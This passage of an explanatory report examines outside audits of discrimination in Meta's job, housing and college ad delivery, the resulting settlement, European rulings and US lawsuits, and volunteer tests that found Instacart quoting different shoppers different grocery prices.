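On Facebook, the gender makeup of the people shown each job ad followed that of the existing workforce. The researchers ran each pair of ads three times in February 2021, with a different audience each time, and all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant gender gap.

The two-proportion test used impressions, the number of times an advertisement appeared, so repeat views by the same person could have inflated the results. If every viewer saw an advertisement k times, z would be too large by a factor of about √k. In the sales comparisons z was 11 or more, so it would fall to the threshold of 1.96 only if the typical viewer had seen the same advertisement about 30 times. Each campaign lasted a day at most, so repeat views are unlikely to explain the results.

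The researchers also ran the pairs on LinkedIn, which doesn't tell advertisers whether viewers are men or women. Using public voter records from North Carolina, they uploaded only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, so they could infer a viewer's sex from the county. Eight of the nine LinkedIn comparisons showed no significant gap. The ninth gap was barely significant and ran opposite to the gender difference between the workforces. It is weak evidence, because nine tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm more than a third of the time.

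The lack of a significant gap on LinkedIn doesn't prove that there was no gap. In one of the driver runs, women accounted for 49% of the Domino's views and 54% of the Instacart views, counting only views for which LinkedIn reported the county. LinkedIn withheld the county for more than two-fifths of views. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine. LinkedIn may well have had a small skew that the test couldn't detect, but its results were very different from Facebook's.

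Facebook could also argue that the advertiser's choice of setting caused the skew. The first round of tests used a setting that aims ads at people likely to take action, such as applying. Imana and colleagues repeated the Facebook tests with a setting that only maximises the number of viewers. The gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for every job. The advertiser's choice of setting therefore seems to explain only part of the skew.

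The design removes differences in qualification but not in interest. Women may be more interested in driving for Instacart than for Domino's, and Facebook may have predicted that correctly. Whether a correct prediction about women in general justifies showing a particular woman fewer job openings is a legal question that experiments with ads can't answer.

### The American settlement

The US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements on 21 June 2022, after an investigation that began in 2018, and filed a settlement at the same time. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum according to the department's web page on the case. Meta also agreed to stop using a tool that let housing advertisers reach people who resembled their existing customers, and to build software,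 which it called the Variance Reduction System, to reduce delivery skew by sex and estimated race.

The agreement covered only housing advertisements. Ebadolahi (2025) notes in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that Meta volunteered to extend the changes to employment and credit.

The system compares two shares. One is a group's share of all the advertising that the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days, and the other is its share of the views of this particular advertisement. For sex, the measure is

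variance = ½ × ( |men's eligible share − men's actual share| + |women's eligible share − women's actual share| )

If half of an advertisement's eligible audience are women but 96% of its viewers are men, the variance is ½ × (0.46 + 0.46) = 0.46, so 46% of the views would have to move from men to women to match the eligible audience. While a campaign runs, the system raises or lowers the bids to reduce the variance. The variance by sex had to be no more than 0.10 for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views. The corresponding target for estimated race was 81%.

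Meta paid a consulting firm, Guidehouse, to verify compliance every four months. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied, but it couldn't look inside Meta's systems to check them. In their 2025 study, Imana and colleagues tested the variance reduction system from outside by buying the same advertisement with and without it. They found that it reduced the variance but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people.

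The researchers also objected to the targets. Because the targets count views instead of people, Meta could meet them by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women. It could also meet them by cutting men's views without giving women any more. As an alternative, the researchers tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so fairness does not require the extra expense.

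The settlement's four-year term has run out, so it no longer requires Meta to correct how advertisements are delivered. For job advertisements, the correction was always voluntary. The Justice Department's announcement, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, gave 27 June 2026 as the end of court oversight. A month earlier, *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of ways to reduce delivery skew, still described the system as active for housing, credit and employment advertisements. In September, Meta's help pages still had rules for employment advertisements as a special category, according to a comparison of page versions by ConductAtlas (2026). But that category also limits how advertisers may target people, so Meta could have kept it even if it had stopped correcting delivery.

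### Global Witness tests six countries

Meta made these changes to delivery in the United States. In the UK, the campaign group Global Witness had already run its own test in 2021 with advertisements for four real jobs. It then repeated the test in the UK and extended it to France, the Netherlands, Ireland, India and South Africa.

The method was simple. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that the group specified only that viewers had to be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. It chose a setting that sends advertisements to the people most likely to click, and Facebook decided which of the eligible adults saw each one. Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann recalled in an October 2026 interview, Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that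 the vacancies came from the job site Indeed and that the group used gender-neutral pictures and wording.

The table converts the main results to the share of viewers who were women. The British figures are from 2021. Most of the others come from the group's June 2023 press release, which the British news site Ekklesia reprinted. The Dutch mechanic figure comes from the complainants' law firm, in Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*. The Indian and South African figures come from a CNN report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

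| Country | Job advertised | Women among viewers |
|---|---|---|
| UK (2021) | Mechanic | 4% |
| UK (2021) | Pilot | 25% |
| UK (2021) | Psychologist | 77% |
| UK (2021) | Nursery nurse | 95% |
| Netherlands | Mechanic | 4% |
| Netherlands | Chef | 21% |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% |
| France | Pilot | about 25% |
| France | Psychologist | 88% |
| India | Psychologist | 39% |
| South Africa | Pilot | 45% |
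| All six countries | Mechanic | 9.1% |
| All six countries | Preschool teacher | 78.6% |

The Indian psychologist advertisement may be an exception to the stereotype, but one percentage isn't enough to tell. Facebook's users in India are mostly men, so an audience that is 39% women could still contain more women than an even-handed system would have picked. It is more informative to compare advertisements in the same country with the same targeting, and in the Netherlands their audiences ranged from 4% to 97% women. The press release doesn't give the number of viewers, but a gap that wide would be statistically significant with a few dozen people per advertisement.

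This was scientifically weaker than the 2021 American study. Global Witness compared ads for mechanics with ads for receptionists, so differences in training, experience and interest could all have contributed to the result. A US company would have immediately pointed to those differences.

Meta responded that it restricted how advertisers could target job advertisements and did not let them target by gender. That was true, and its developer documentation, *Ads and Commerce*, lists the restrictions. But the response addresses only the first step, in which the advertiser chooses an eligible audience. Global Witness hadn't targeted by gender, and its complaint was about the second step, in which Facebook chooses who in that audience sees the advertisement.

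On 12 June 2023 Global Witness and its partners complained to the equality bodies of the Netherlands and France. They also complained to both countries' data protection authorities.

### Who has to prove what

In an ordinary civil case, the person who makes a claim has to prove it. European equality law can shift that burden to the other side. In the 1980s the Danish company Danfoss paid individual supplements under a system so opaque that women could see they earned less on average but not why. In 1989 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if women showed a lower average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate. Without this rule, workers would have had no effective way to enforce equal pay.

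EU directives later made this the general rule on the presumption of discrimination. Once a complainant has raised the presumption, the other side can rebut it by showing that the suspected treatment didn't happen or had nothing to do with the protected characteristic. If the claim is of indirect discrimination, the other side can also justify the practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

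The rule does not give complainants access to the other side's files. Galina Meister, an engineer, had twice been turned down by a German company and wanted to know whom it had hired instead. In 2012 the same court decided that she had no right to this information, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count towards a presumption of discrimination.

### The Dutch decision

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the firm that represented the complainants, the Institute reasoned that showing job advertisements to users is a service, so Dutch equal treatment law applies to the company that provides it. The firm says the Institute also found that Global Witness's tests were enough to establish a presumption of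 indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut.

Meta acknowledged that a user's gender could be one of the data points in its algorithm and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping, according to a passage Dotto quotes in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* adds that the system learns from clicks, which can build bias into the profiles it uses unless someone monitors them.

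The Institute concluded that Meta had a duty to do that monitoring, to investigate how far its algorithm stereotyped people, and to take steps to neutralise the effect. Meta had not shown that it did so. This may be the most useful part of the decision for outsiders, because a company can no longer protect itself by not measuring its delivery skew. Without those measurements, it has no evidence to rebut a presumption of discrimination.

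Once the presumption was established, Meta had to supply an innocent reason for the skew. Global Witness did not have to explain how the software worked, or to rule out every innocent reason why mechanics' advertisements might go to men, as Imana and colleagues had tried to do. It would also have been awkward for Meta to argue that the skew was unavoidable, because it was already running a system to reduce it in the United States.

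The complainants had also alleged age discrimination, because some age groups saw the advertisements more than others, but Bannor told Anadolu Agency that the Institute did not find any. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

The decision is not legally binding. If the dispute goes to court, the judges must consider the Institute's findings but can reach a different conclusion. Meta declined to comment when CNN asked about the ruling.

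### The French decision

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. As NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports, it found that Facebook's system treated users differently because of their gender and that this was indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make their job advertising non-discriminatory and gave them three months to say how. (The complainants called this apparently the first decision of its kind by a European regulator, which is only true if their own Dutch victory eight months earlier doesn't count.)

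In early November, a Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options." Recommendations from the Défenseur des droits are not binding. If a company ignores one, the authority can order it to comply by a deadline and then publish a special report on the refusal, but it can't impose a fine. It can also present its views to a court in a related lawsuit.

The three months ended in January 2026. Anadolu Agency reported on both cases in October 2026 without mentioning an appeal or any change to Facebook's ad delivery in response. Meta has little reason to appeal, since neither decision compels it to do anything. The campaigners would probably have to sue to get an enforceable order.

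### When the records answer back

The Dutch Institute had already applied the same rule to software in a case that ended differently. During the pandemic, the university VU Amsterdam used the program Proctorio to monitor students through their webcams while they took exams at home. Robin Pocornie, a Black bioinformatics student, said that the program repeatedly failed to detect her face and that she had to shine a bright light on herself to take her exams. In July 2022 she complained to the Institute that the university had discriminated against her by using the program.

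Her evidence was much thinner than Global Witness's in one respect, because she hadn't tested the software on matched faces and had only her own exams to go on. She could add published research that had found face-detection software often works less well on darker skin. In December 2022 the Institute accepted that these facts together raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, and gave the university a chance to rebut it.

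The university submitted data that the software had logged during her exams. In October 2023 the Institute concluded from this evidence that the software had not put her at a disadvantage because of her skin colour, but it faulted the university for handling her complaint carelessly.

Pocornie's complaint concerned particular exams, so it could be rebutted with logs of those exams, but the logs couldn't establish that Proctorio recognised all faces equally well. A presumption built on one person's experience is easy to rebut with that person's records, even if the general suspicion is sound. Global Witness complained about a pattern, so to rebut the presumption Meta would have needed to show that the pattern was absent from its wider delivery data, that something other than gender explained it, or that it was justified.

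The university also held the logs and could decide what analysis to present, while a student could at most criticise the result. Shifting the burden of proof gives the record-holder a reason to disclose its records, but it may disclose only those that suit it. An equality body without its own technical staff can find it hard to tell whether anything is missing. Complainants who expect this can ask early on for the raw logs, the settings in use on the day and comparable records for other people. They may not get them, but under the Meister ruling a refusal can help their case.

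Going to an equality body also helps people who can't know what they have missed, because Dutch law lets organisations bring a complaint on behalf of the people whose interests they defend. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann therefore did not have to find a woman who would have applied for the mechanic's job if Facebook had shown it to her.

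## College advertisements on Facebook and Instagram: race and the right to sue

Facebook tells advertisers how many women and men saw an advertisement, which made Global Witness's test easy to run, but it doesn't report viewers' race. Researchers who suspected that Facebook steered college advertisements by race had to infer viewers' race from their location when they saw the advertisements. Their study is now the main evidence in a lawsuit against Meta in Washington, D.C. The local court there let the case proceed, but federal courts have been more reluctant to hear complaints from people about advertisements they never saw.

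### How location can reveal race

Meta doesn't let advertisers target by race either. But it does let them upload a list of people to reach, and it reports how many people saw the advertisement in each television market, a region such as Charlotte or Raleigh-Durham. North Carolina publishes its voter register, which includes each voter's race. (Only a few states record this.)

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) combined these three things, much as they had in 2021 to infer the sex of LinkedIn users. They divided the television markets that cover North Carolina into two groups. They drew 15,000 Black voters at random from the first group and 15,000 white voters from the second, and uploaded all 30,000 as the audience for two advertisements. A view in the first group, which included Raleigh, therefore presumably came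 from a Black voter, and a view in the second, which included Charlotte, from a white voter. The researchers ignored views from outside these markets.

With this arrangement, a difference between places can look like a racial gap. If a college is better known around Raleigh than around Charlotte, for example, its advertisement may reach more people in Raleigh. The researchers therefore repeated each test with a flipped audience, taking the Black voters from the second group of markets and the white voters from the first. Suppose race adds 6 percentage points to the Black share of a college's viewers, and being well known in Raleigh adds 2. The first test will show a gap of 8 points and the flipped test a gap of 4. A gap that came only from place would change sign between the two tests.

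People also travel and move house. A Black voter from Raleigh who opens Facebook in Charlotte counts as white. If this happens to a share m of the viewers of each race, then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2m)

If 5% of viewers were counted in the wrong group of markets, a true gap of 7 points would be measured as 6.3 points. Such errors shrink a gap but can't create one, unless they are more common among one advertisement's viewers than the other's. They are probably rare. In the results the plaintiff later quoted in court, the Black and white shares add up to more than 99%, so presumably very few viewers were outside the mapped regions.

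Differences in how much people use the platform can have a larger effect. In additional tests, the researchers used whole states, pairing Black voters from Florida with white voters from North Carolina, and then the reverse. About 52% of the people who saw one for-profit college's advertisement were Black with the first audience, and 70% with the second. The researchers suspect that people in the two states use the platform differently, but only Meta has the data to check. A single percentage from this method therefore means little, and, as in the job tests, only the difference between the paired advertisements is informative.

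### Pairing the colleges

For-profit colleges in the United States have long recruited heavily among Black people, who make up 25% of their students but 14% of students at public colleges. Imana and colleagues expected Meta's software to have learned this pattern, and so to show a for-profit college's advertisement to relatively more Black people than a similar public college's. They had used the same reasoning about employers in their 2021 study.

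The researchers looked for colleges with at least 5,000 students that advertised on Meta's platforms, offered part-time degrees online and accepted about half or more of their applicants. Distance from campus matters less when courses are online, and applicants' school grades matter less when admission is easy. Three for-profit and nine public colleges qualified. The researchers matched the for-profit colleges whose students were most disproportionately Black with the public colleges whose students were most disproportionately white.

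| For-profit college (Black students) | Public college (Black students) | Significant gaps, neutral advertisements | Significant gaps, realistic advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer (79%) | Colorado State (7%) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| American InterContinental (29%) | Fort Hays State (2%) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Monroe (42%) | Arizona State (7%) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The neutral advertisements showed a campus or a logo and no people, and their headlines differed only in the college's name. Each ran for 24 hours on a $50 budget and was set to optimize for clicks to the college's website. The tests took place between April 2023 and April 2024, after Meta had begun correcting the delivery of housing advertisements under its 2022 settlement. That correction did not cover education advertisements.

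### What the tests found

In all six tests with neutral advertisements, Black people made up a larger share of the for-profit college's viewers than of the public college's, and the gap was statistically significant in five. In one of those five, the shares were 54.0% and 46.6%.

At least 1,500 people saw each advertisement. With exactly 1,500, the two-proportion test gives a z of about 4 for these figures, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The researchers used a threshold of 1.64 instead of the usual 1.96 because they had predicted the direction of the gap and tested only for a gap in that direction. The one gap that missed the threshold must have been smaller than about 3 points. Their conclusions also held after Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for several tests run at once.

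Unlike the 2021 study of job advertisements, this one counted people instead of views, so repeat views couldn't inflate the result. Some people will have seen both advertisements, which breaks the formula's assumption of independent samples. But the overlap makes the two sets of viewers more alike, so if anything the formula understates z.

The researchers then used advertisements that the colleges had run. Most of the for-profit colleges' pictures showed Black people and most of the public colleges' showed white people, so the researchers picked one typical advertisement for each college. All six gaps were significant and wider than before. In one test, 54.6% of the for-profit college's viewers were Black, compared with 42.4% of the public college's. These tests are closer to what happens in practice, but the pictures differed along with the colleges, so Meta's software may have been responding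 to the face in the picture, which the college chose. The neutral tests are better evidence of how the software treats the colleges.

A final set of tests compared the same public colleges with DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. (Keiser gave up its for-profit status in 2011.) Four of the six gaps in the share of Black viewers were statistically significant. In one test, Black people made up 52% of DeVry's viewers, compared with 44% of Colorado State's.

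These gaps are far smaller than the ones Global Witness found for mechanics and receptionists. Because the audience was half Black and half white, the figures also show roughly how the two groups' chances compared. A Black voter was about 88% as likely as a white voter to see the public college's advertisement in the neutral example, and about 74% as likely in the realistic one. Black voters still saw many advertisements for public colleges, and some of the difference may reflect who was online that day.

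The tests also can't show that Meta's software uses race. It may have predicted interest from things correlated with race, such as which colleges a user's friends had looked at. Like the job tests, these tests don't rule out a real difference in interest, because a college that has recruited Black students for decades will be more familiar to Black users. Imana and colleagues acknowledge the problem of familiarity, but argue that under the disparate impact doctrine it is enough to show that the outcome differs by race, and that Meta then has to justify the difference.

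### The lawsuit in Washington

The Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights group in Washington that runs its own discrimination tests, sued Meta in the D.C. Superior Court on 11 February 2025. It alleged that Meta steers advertisements for for-profit colleges towards Black users and those for public colleges towards white users (Equal Rights Center, 2025). It asked the court to order Meta to stop and to award damages.

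The complaint's figures on who saw college advertisements all come from the 2024 study. It also cites earlier outside research, including the 2019 and 2021 studies of job advertisements, as evidence that Meta has a long record of such steering. In another study, researchers at Northeastern University changed only the person pictured and found that Facebook showed advertisements picturing Black people to audiences with a higher share of Black users. The news organisation ProPublica reported that 87% of the 20,000 people who saw a construction company's job advertisement were men. This is weaker evidence because there was no second advertisement for comparison.

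The complaint also cites tests by the US Justice Department, which sent 150 housing advertisements to people living near two towns, one 60% Black and the other 90% white. Facebook steered the advertisements for homes in each town towards users of that town's majority race. The department had powers that outsiders lack, but like them it bought advertisements and measured who saw them.

### Why the court let the case continue

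Meta asked the D.C. Superior Court to dismiss *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, and Judge Yvonne Williams refused on 24 July 2025. Williams took the factual allegations as true, and her order doesn't mention the 2024 study or assess its method, so the order isn't evidence that the audit was right or wrong.

Meta argued that the group lacked standing because it hadn't identified a particular consumer who could have sued. But D.C. consumer law lets a public-interest organisation sue on behalf of a class of consumers if it has a close enough connection to their interests. Williams held that Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District were such a class, so the group didn't have to find a student who had missed an advertisement for Colorado State.

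The discrimination claim combines the D.C. Human Rights Act with the consumer law. The Act bars businesses that serve the public, including those with no physical premises, from denying anyone equal enjoyment of their services because of race. D.C. courts have held that breaking another law while dealing with consumers can also violate the consumer law. The Equal Rights Center argued that personalised advertisements are a service Meta provides to users, much as the Dutch equality body had reasoned about job advertisements. Williams called this an "archetypal" discrimination claim.

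Williams also accepted the disparate impact claim. The plaintiff had to identify a specific practice and connect it to the disparity, and the delivery algorithm was specific enough at this stage. A separate deception claim survived too. Meta tells users that it picks advertisements for their relevance, and the group says this misleads people if race plays a part.

Meta's last defence was Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for content that others provide. The colleges wrote the advertisements, so Meta argued the lawsuit would hold it responsible for their content. Williams disagreed, because the alleged harm came from Meta's choice of who saw each advertisement. Meta would have had nothing to deliver without the colleges' content, but that wasn't enough to bring the case under Section 230.

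Meta had also objected that the complaint didn't show how many Black users in the District had received for-profit colleges' advertisements, or how many had enrolled and done worse as a result. Williams treated this as a question about the merits, to be decided later. The objection is reasonable, and Meta can raise it again. The people in the audit were voters in North Carolina and Florida, so the group will have to show that the software does the same thing in the District.

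Meta may also argue that it shows people what is relevant to them. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, responds with a 1950 Supreme Court ruling on railway segregation. The Court held that a railway couldn't justify refusing a passenger by pointing to low average demand among people of the same race. By that reasoning, a Black user who wants to hear about Arizona State is entitled to equal treatment, whatever other Black users tend to click on. No court has yet decided whether the analogy holds for advertisements. Brody formerly led the legal team that developed the case against Meta.

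The case appears to be still pending in late 2026, with no reported ruling since July 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, lists it as ongoing. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing the plaintiff, still describes it as a live case in *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising practices*. If the case reaches discovery, the Equal Rights Center could ask for Meta's own delivery records, which would cover the District directly.

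Courts elsewhere have since rejected Meta's Section 230 defense in cases about the design of its platforms, though their decisions don't bind the D.C. court. Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that the state's highest court made much the same distinction between a platform's design and the content on it. In August, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Meta can't immediately appeal a ruling denying it Section 230 protection, so it may have to go through discovery first.

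### Testers in federal court

To sue in federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete, personal injury. The Supreme Court decided in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982) that someone who goes looking for discrimination can meet this requirement. Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, had asked the same company about flats near Richmond, Virginia, though neither intended to rent one. The company told Willis about vacancies and told Coleman there were none. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, so the lie injured Coleman even though she was only testing. Willis had received a truthful answer and couldn't sue on that ground.

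This rule helps people who ask a question and get a discriminatory answer, but it does little for researchers who buy advertisements. Imana and colleagues were the advertisers, so nobody withheld an advertisement from them. The people who weren't shown the public colleges' advertisements didn't know about the test.

Rosemarie Vargas's case was closer to *Havens*. Vargas, a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent, was looking for a home in Manhattan in early 2019. She and a white friend sat side by side and searched Facebook's Marketplace with the same criteria. The friend saw more housing advertisements, in places that Vargas preferred. Vargas and others sued, alleging that Facebook had given advertisers tools to exclude people like them.

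In the Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), two of the three judges held that this was enough for standing. Vargas didn't have to identify the advertisements she had missed, since her complaint was that Facebook had hidden them. The two judges also rejected Facebook's Section 230 defence, because Facebook had created the categories and the tools for excluding people. The third judge pointed out that the friend might have been looking at free listings, to which those tools didn't apply. The majority thought it plausible that at least one of the listings was a paid advertisement and left the proof for later. The decision is not binding precedent.

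### Why a missed advertisement may not be an injury

Neuhtah Opiotennione, 55, was looking for a flat around Washington, D.C. Several property managers had aimed their Facebook advertisements at people aged 50 or younger. She sued them for age discrimination, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, ruled unanimously that she lacked standing to sue. The court assumed the age limits were real, so she did not lose for lack of evidence that the companies had excluded older people.

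Judge Rushing (2025), in *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company*, reasoned that millions of people never saw these advertisements, including many who were young enough to be shown them, and that being in the excluded age group didn't set Opiotennione apart from everyone else over 50. Opiotennione had scrolled through her feed and waited, whereas Coleman had asked about a flat and Vargas had run a search. The companies' websites gave the same rental information to anyone who visited them. The judge added that even without the age limit, Opiotennione might not have seen the advertisements, because the companies also targeted people by interest and Facebook's algorithm then chose among those who were left.

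The last reason is a particular problem for anyone complaining about delivery skew. Suppose an advertisement reaches 5% of the white users in its audience and 4% of the Black users. If Facebook had reached 5% of both groups, then out of 100,000 Black users, 1,000 more would have seen the advertisement. But nobody can tell which 1,000, and each individual can show only a 1% chance of having been one of them.

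Vargas's search was a much weaker experiment than the college study because it compared only two people. They differed in many ways besides ethnicity, and Facebook may have had other reasons to show them different results. But Vargas was personally affected, and she had asked for the information. A careful audit of thousands of strangers can establish discrimination against a group without giving any member of it standing to sue in federal court.

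The choice of court therefore matters. Opiotennione relied partly on the same two D.C. laws as the Equal Rights Center, but a federal court must apply the Constitution's injury requirement whatever local law allows. In an earlier federal case, the Northern District of California's *Opiotennione v. Facebook, Inc.* (2020), she had also failed to show an injury from missing advertisements for financial services. A California state court, however, held that a woman had suffered actual harm when Facebook's tools kept life insurance advertisements from her, because she lost the information in them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Court Rules Meta Advertising Lawsuit Can Continue*.

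Claims under state law can fail too. A court dismissed the claims of a 37-year-old man who sued Woodbury University under California's civil-rights law, alleging that it had shown its Facebook advertisements only to women aged 18 to 24 (Goldman, *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User*).

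## Grocery prices on Instacart: shoppers filling the same basket at once

Customers of Instacart, an American grocery-ordering app, cannot see what other customers would pay for the same groceries. In September 2025, the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the news outlet More Perfect Union got volunteers to fill the same basket at the same time and compare prices. They found that Instacart was quoting different shoppers different prices. Within two weeks of the findings coming out, Instacart ended the price tests that caused the differences.

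The organisations had good reason to investigate Instacart, which in 2022 bought Eversight, a company whose software runs price experiments for shops and brands. Instacart claimed on its website that the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1% to 3%, and told retailers that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." It called the price changes for any one shopper negligible. Outsiders therefore knew that experiments took place, but not where or how often, or how much prices differed.

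### Five shopping sessions

*Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), Groundwork Collaborative's report on the test, describes five sessions covering two Target stores and three Safeway stores. Four took place by video call. Volunteers opened Instacart, selected the store and added 18 to 20 specified items while researchers talked them through it. At the end of the hour, they took screenshots without buying anything and answered a survey about themselves. For the fifth session, participants sat together in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington, D.C.

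Two people who compare grocery receipts learn little, because prices differ between branches and change from day to day. Having everyone shop at the same store at the same time rules out both explanations. Choosing pickup rules out a third, that prices include some of the cost of delivery to distant homes. In the Target sessions, shoppers entered the store's own address for delivery, which has the same effect. The conference-room session also ruled out differences in the shoppers' physical location, and prices varied there just as they did online. A price change during the hour could explain two prices for an item, but it could hardly explain five.

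Of the 437 people who took part, only 193 supplied usable data. Some didn't want to create an account or had trouble with the screenshots. Others chose the wrong branch or the wrong size of box. Losing more than half the sample does much less damage here than it would in an opinion poll, because people who drop out can't cause the remaining shoppers to see different prices for the same eggs. Undetected mistakes are a bigger concern, because a shopper who chose a larger box of cereal could appear to have been shown a higher price for the same product. The researchers checked the store and products in the screenshots. They also found groups of shoppers whose prices matched on every item, which random mistakes would not produce.

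The dropouts and the recruitment make it uncertain how many customers saw each price. Many volunteers were Consumer Reports members who had joined earlier research projects, and all of them could manage a video call, a shopping app and screenshots at once. The online sessions produced an average of about 45 usable baskets each, so when Groundwork Collaborative reports that 8% of shoppers saw a given price, that is three or four people.

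A group of 45 shoppers can still find prices that two friends comparing phones would miss. If a share s of customers see a particular price, the probability that n randomly chosen customers all miss it is (1 − s)ⁿ. For a price shown to 8% of customers, two friends will miss it about 85% of the time, and 45 shoppers about 2% of the time.

### What the shoppers saw

Instacart showed more than one price for 74% of the items. On those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Washington Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. The 74% figure covers only the items in these baskets, and may be slightly too low even for them, because 45 shoppers have about a 40% chance of missing a price shown to only 2% of customers.

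Basket totals varied less than the prices of individual items. A quarter of the items had the same price for every shopper, and a shopper who paid more for one product often paid less for another. One shopper with the lowest total was charged the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

| Store | Lowest total quoted | Highest total quoted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
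| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Another Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

Groundwork Collaborative puts the average gap between baskets at about 7%. The gaps in the table average 6.3%, perhaps because the group didn't publish every total.

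In Saint Paul, nearly all the shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw identical prices. The software must therefore have assigned many of the prices together. If it had picked a price for each item separately, 15 items with two prices each would have allowed 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations of prices, and two shoppers would almost never have seen the same one.

The screenshots also showed that advertised discounts varied between shoppers. Every shopper at one Washington Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59. US guidance treats a markdown from a fictitious original price as deceptive, so this could be a bigger legal problem for Instacart than the differences in what people paid.

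In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found signs of similar experiments at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. Groundwork Collaborative left this check out of its main figures.

### The $1,200 estimate

Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. It used Instacart's own figure for grocery spending, $363 per person per month, which comes to $17,424 a year for four people. Seven per cent of that is $1,220.

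The arithmetic is right, but 7% is the gap between the most and least expensive baskets, so the estimate compares a household that always gets the highest total with one that always gets the lowest. Few households would be either. In North Canton, 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals and 13% saw the highest. The average total there was about $86.10, 2% above the lowest. Over a year, a 2% difference comes to roughly $340. The average shopper in Seattle did worse, because only 8% got the lowest total. Even these comparisons assume that everyone would have paid the lowest price without the experiment, which the test can't show.

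If Instacart assigned prices at random, a household's gains and losses would also tend to cancel out over time. Suppose a coin toss decides each week whether a household pays 3.5% more or 3.5% less than the average. On a weekly shop of $335, it gains or loses about $12. After 52 weeks, the typical net gain or loss is $12 × √52, or about $85, which is about half a per cent of its yearly spending.

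This assumes that households are randomly assigned to a group again each week. A household that stayed in an expensive group for months would lose more. Each volunteer filled only one basket, so the study can't show how long people stayed in a group. Instacart described its tests as short-term.

### Price variation and personalised pricing

Price variation means people see different prices for the same thing, for whatever reason. Personalised pricing is the special case where a company uses data about a customer to set that customer's price. A random experiment produces price variation without personalisation, and a single shopper cannot tell it from personalised pricing by looking at their own phone.

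The researchers looked for personalisation by comparing average prices between shoppers of different ages, races, sexes and incomes, and between frequent and occasional Instacart users. They then ran regressions that accounted for several of these characteristics at once and compared only shoppers looking at the same product. The remaining differences were small and not statistically significant.

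This is fairly good evidence against large demographic differences. Judging by the spread of totals in North Canton, a comparison between two halves of the sample would usually have detected a gap of about 1% in the basket total, but could easily have missed a gap of 0.5%. The evidence on shopping history is weaker because the researchers didn't collect that history in the Safeway sessions. They also couldn't test for things Instacart might know but a short survey doesn't ask about, such as what else a person had looked at in the app. If the volunteers were unusually alike, the test would also have been less likely to detect targeting.

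Consistent with these results, Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data, but said that food brands that advertise through Instacart may use behavioural data to decide on discounts. The test therefore showed that prices varied, but not that they were personalised.

Consumer Reports also surveyed 2,240 American adults that September. Of those who had used Instacart in the past year, 72% did not want it to charge people different prices for any reason (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

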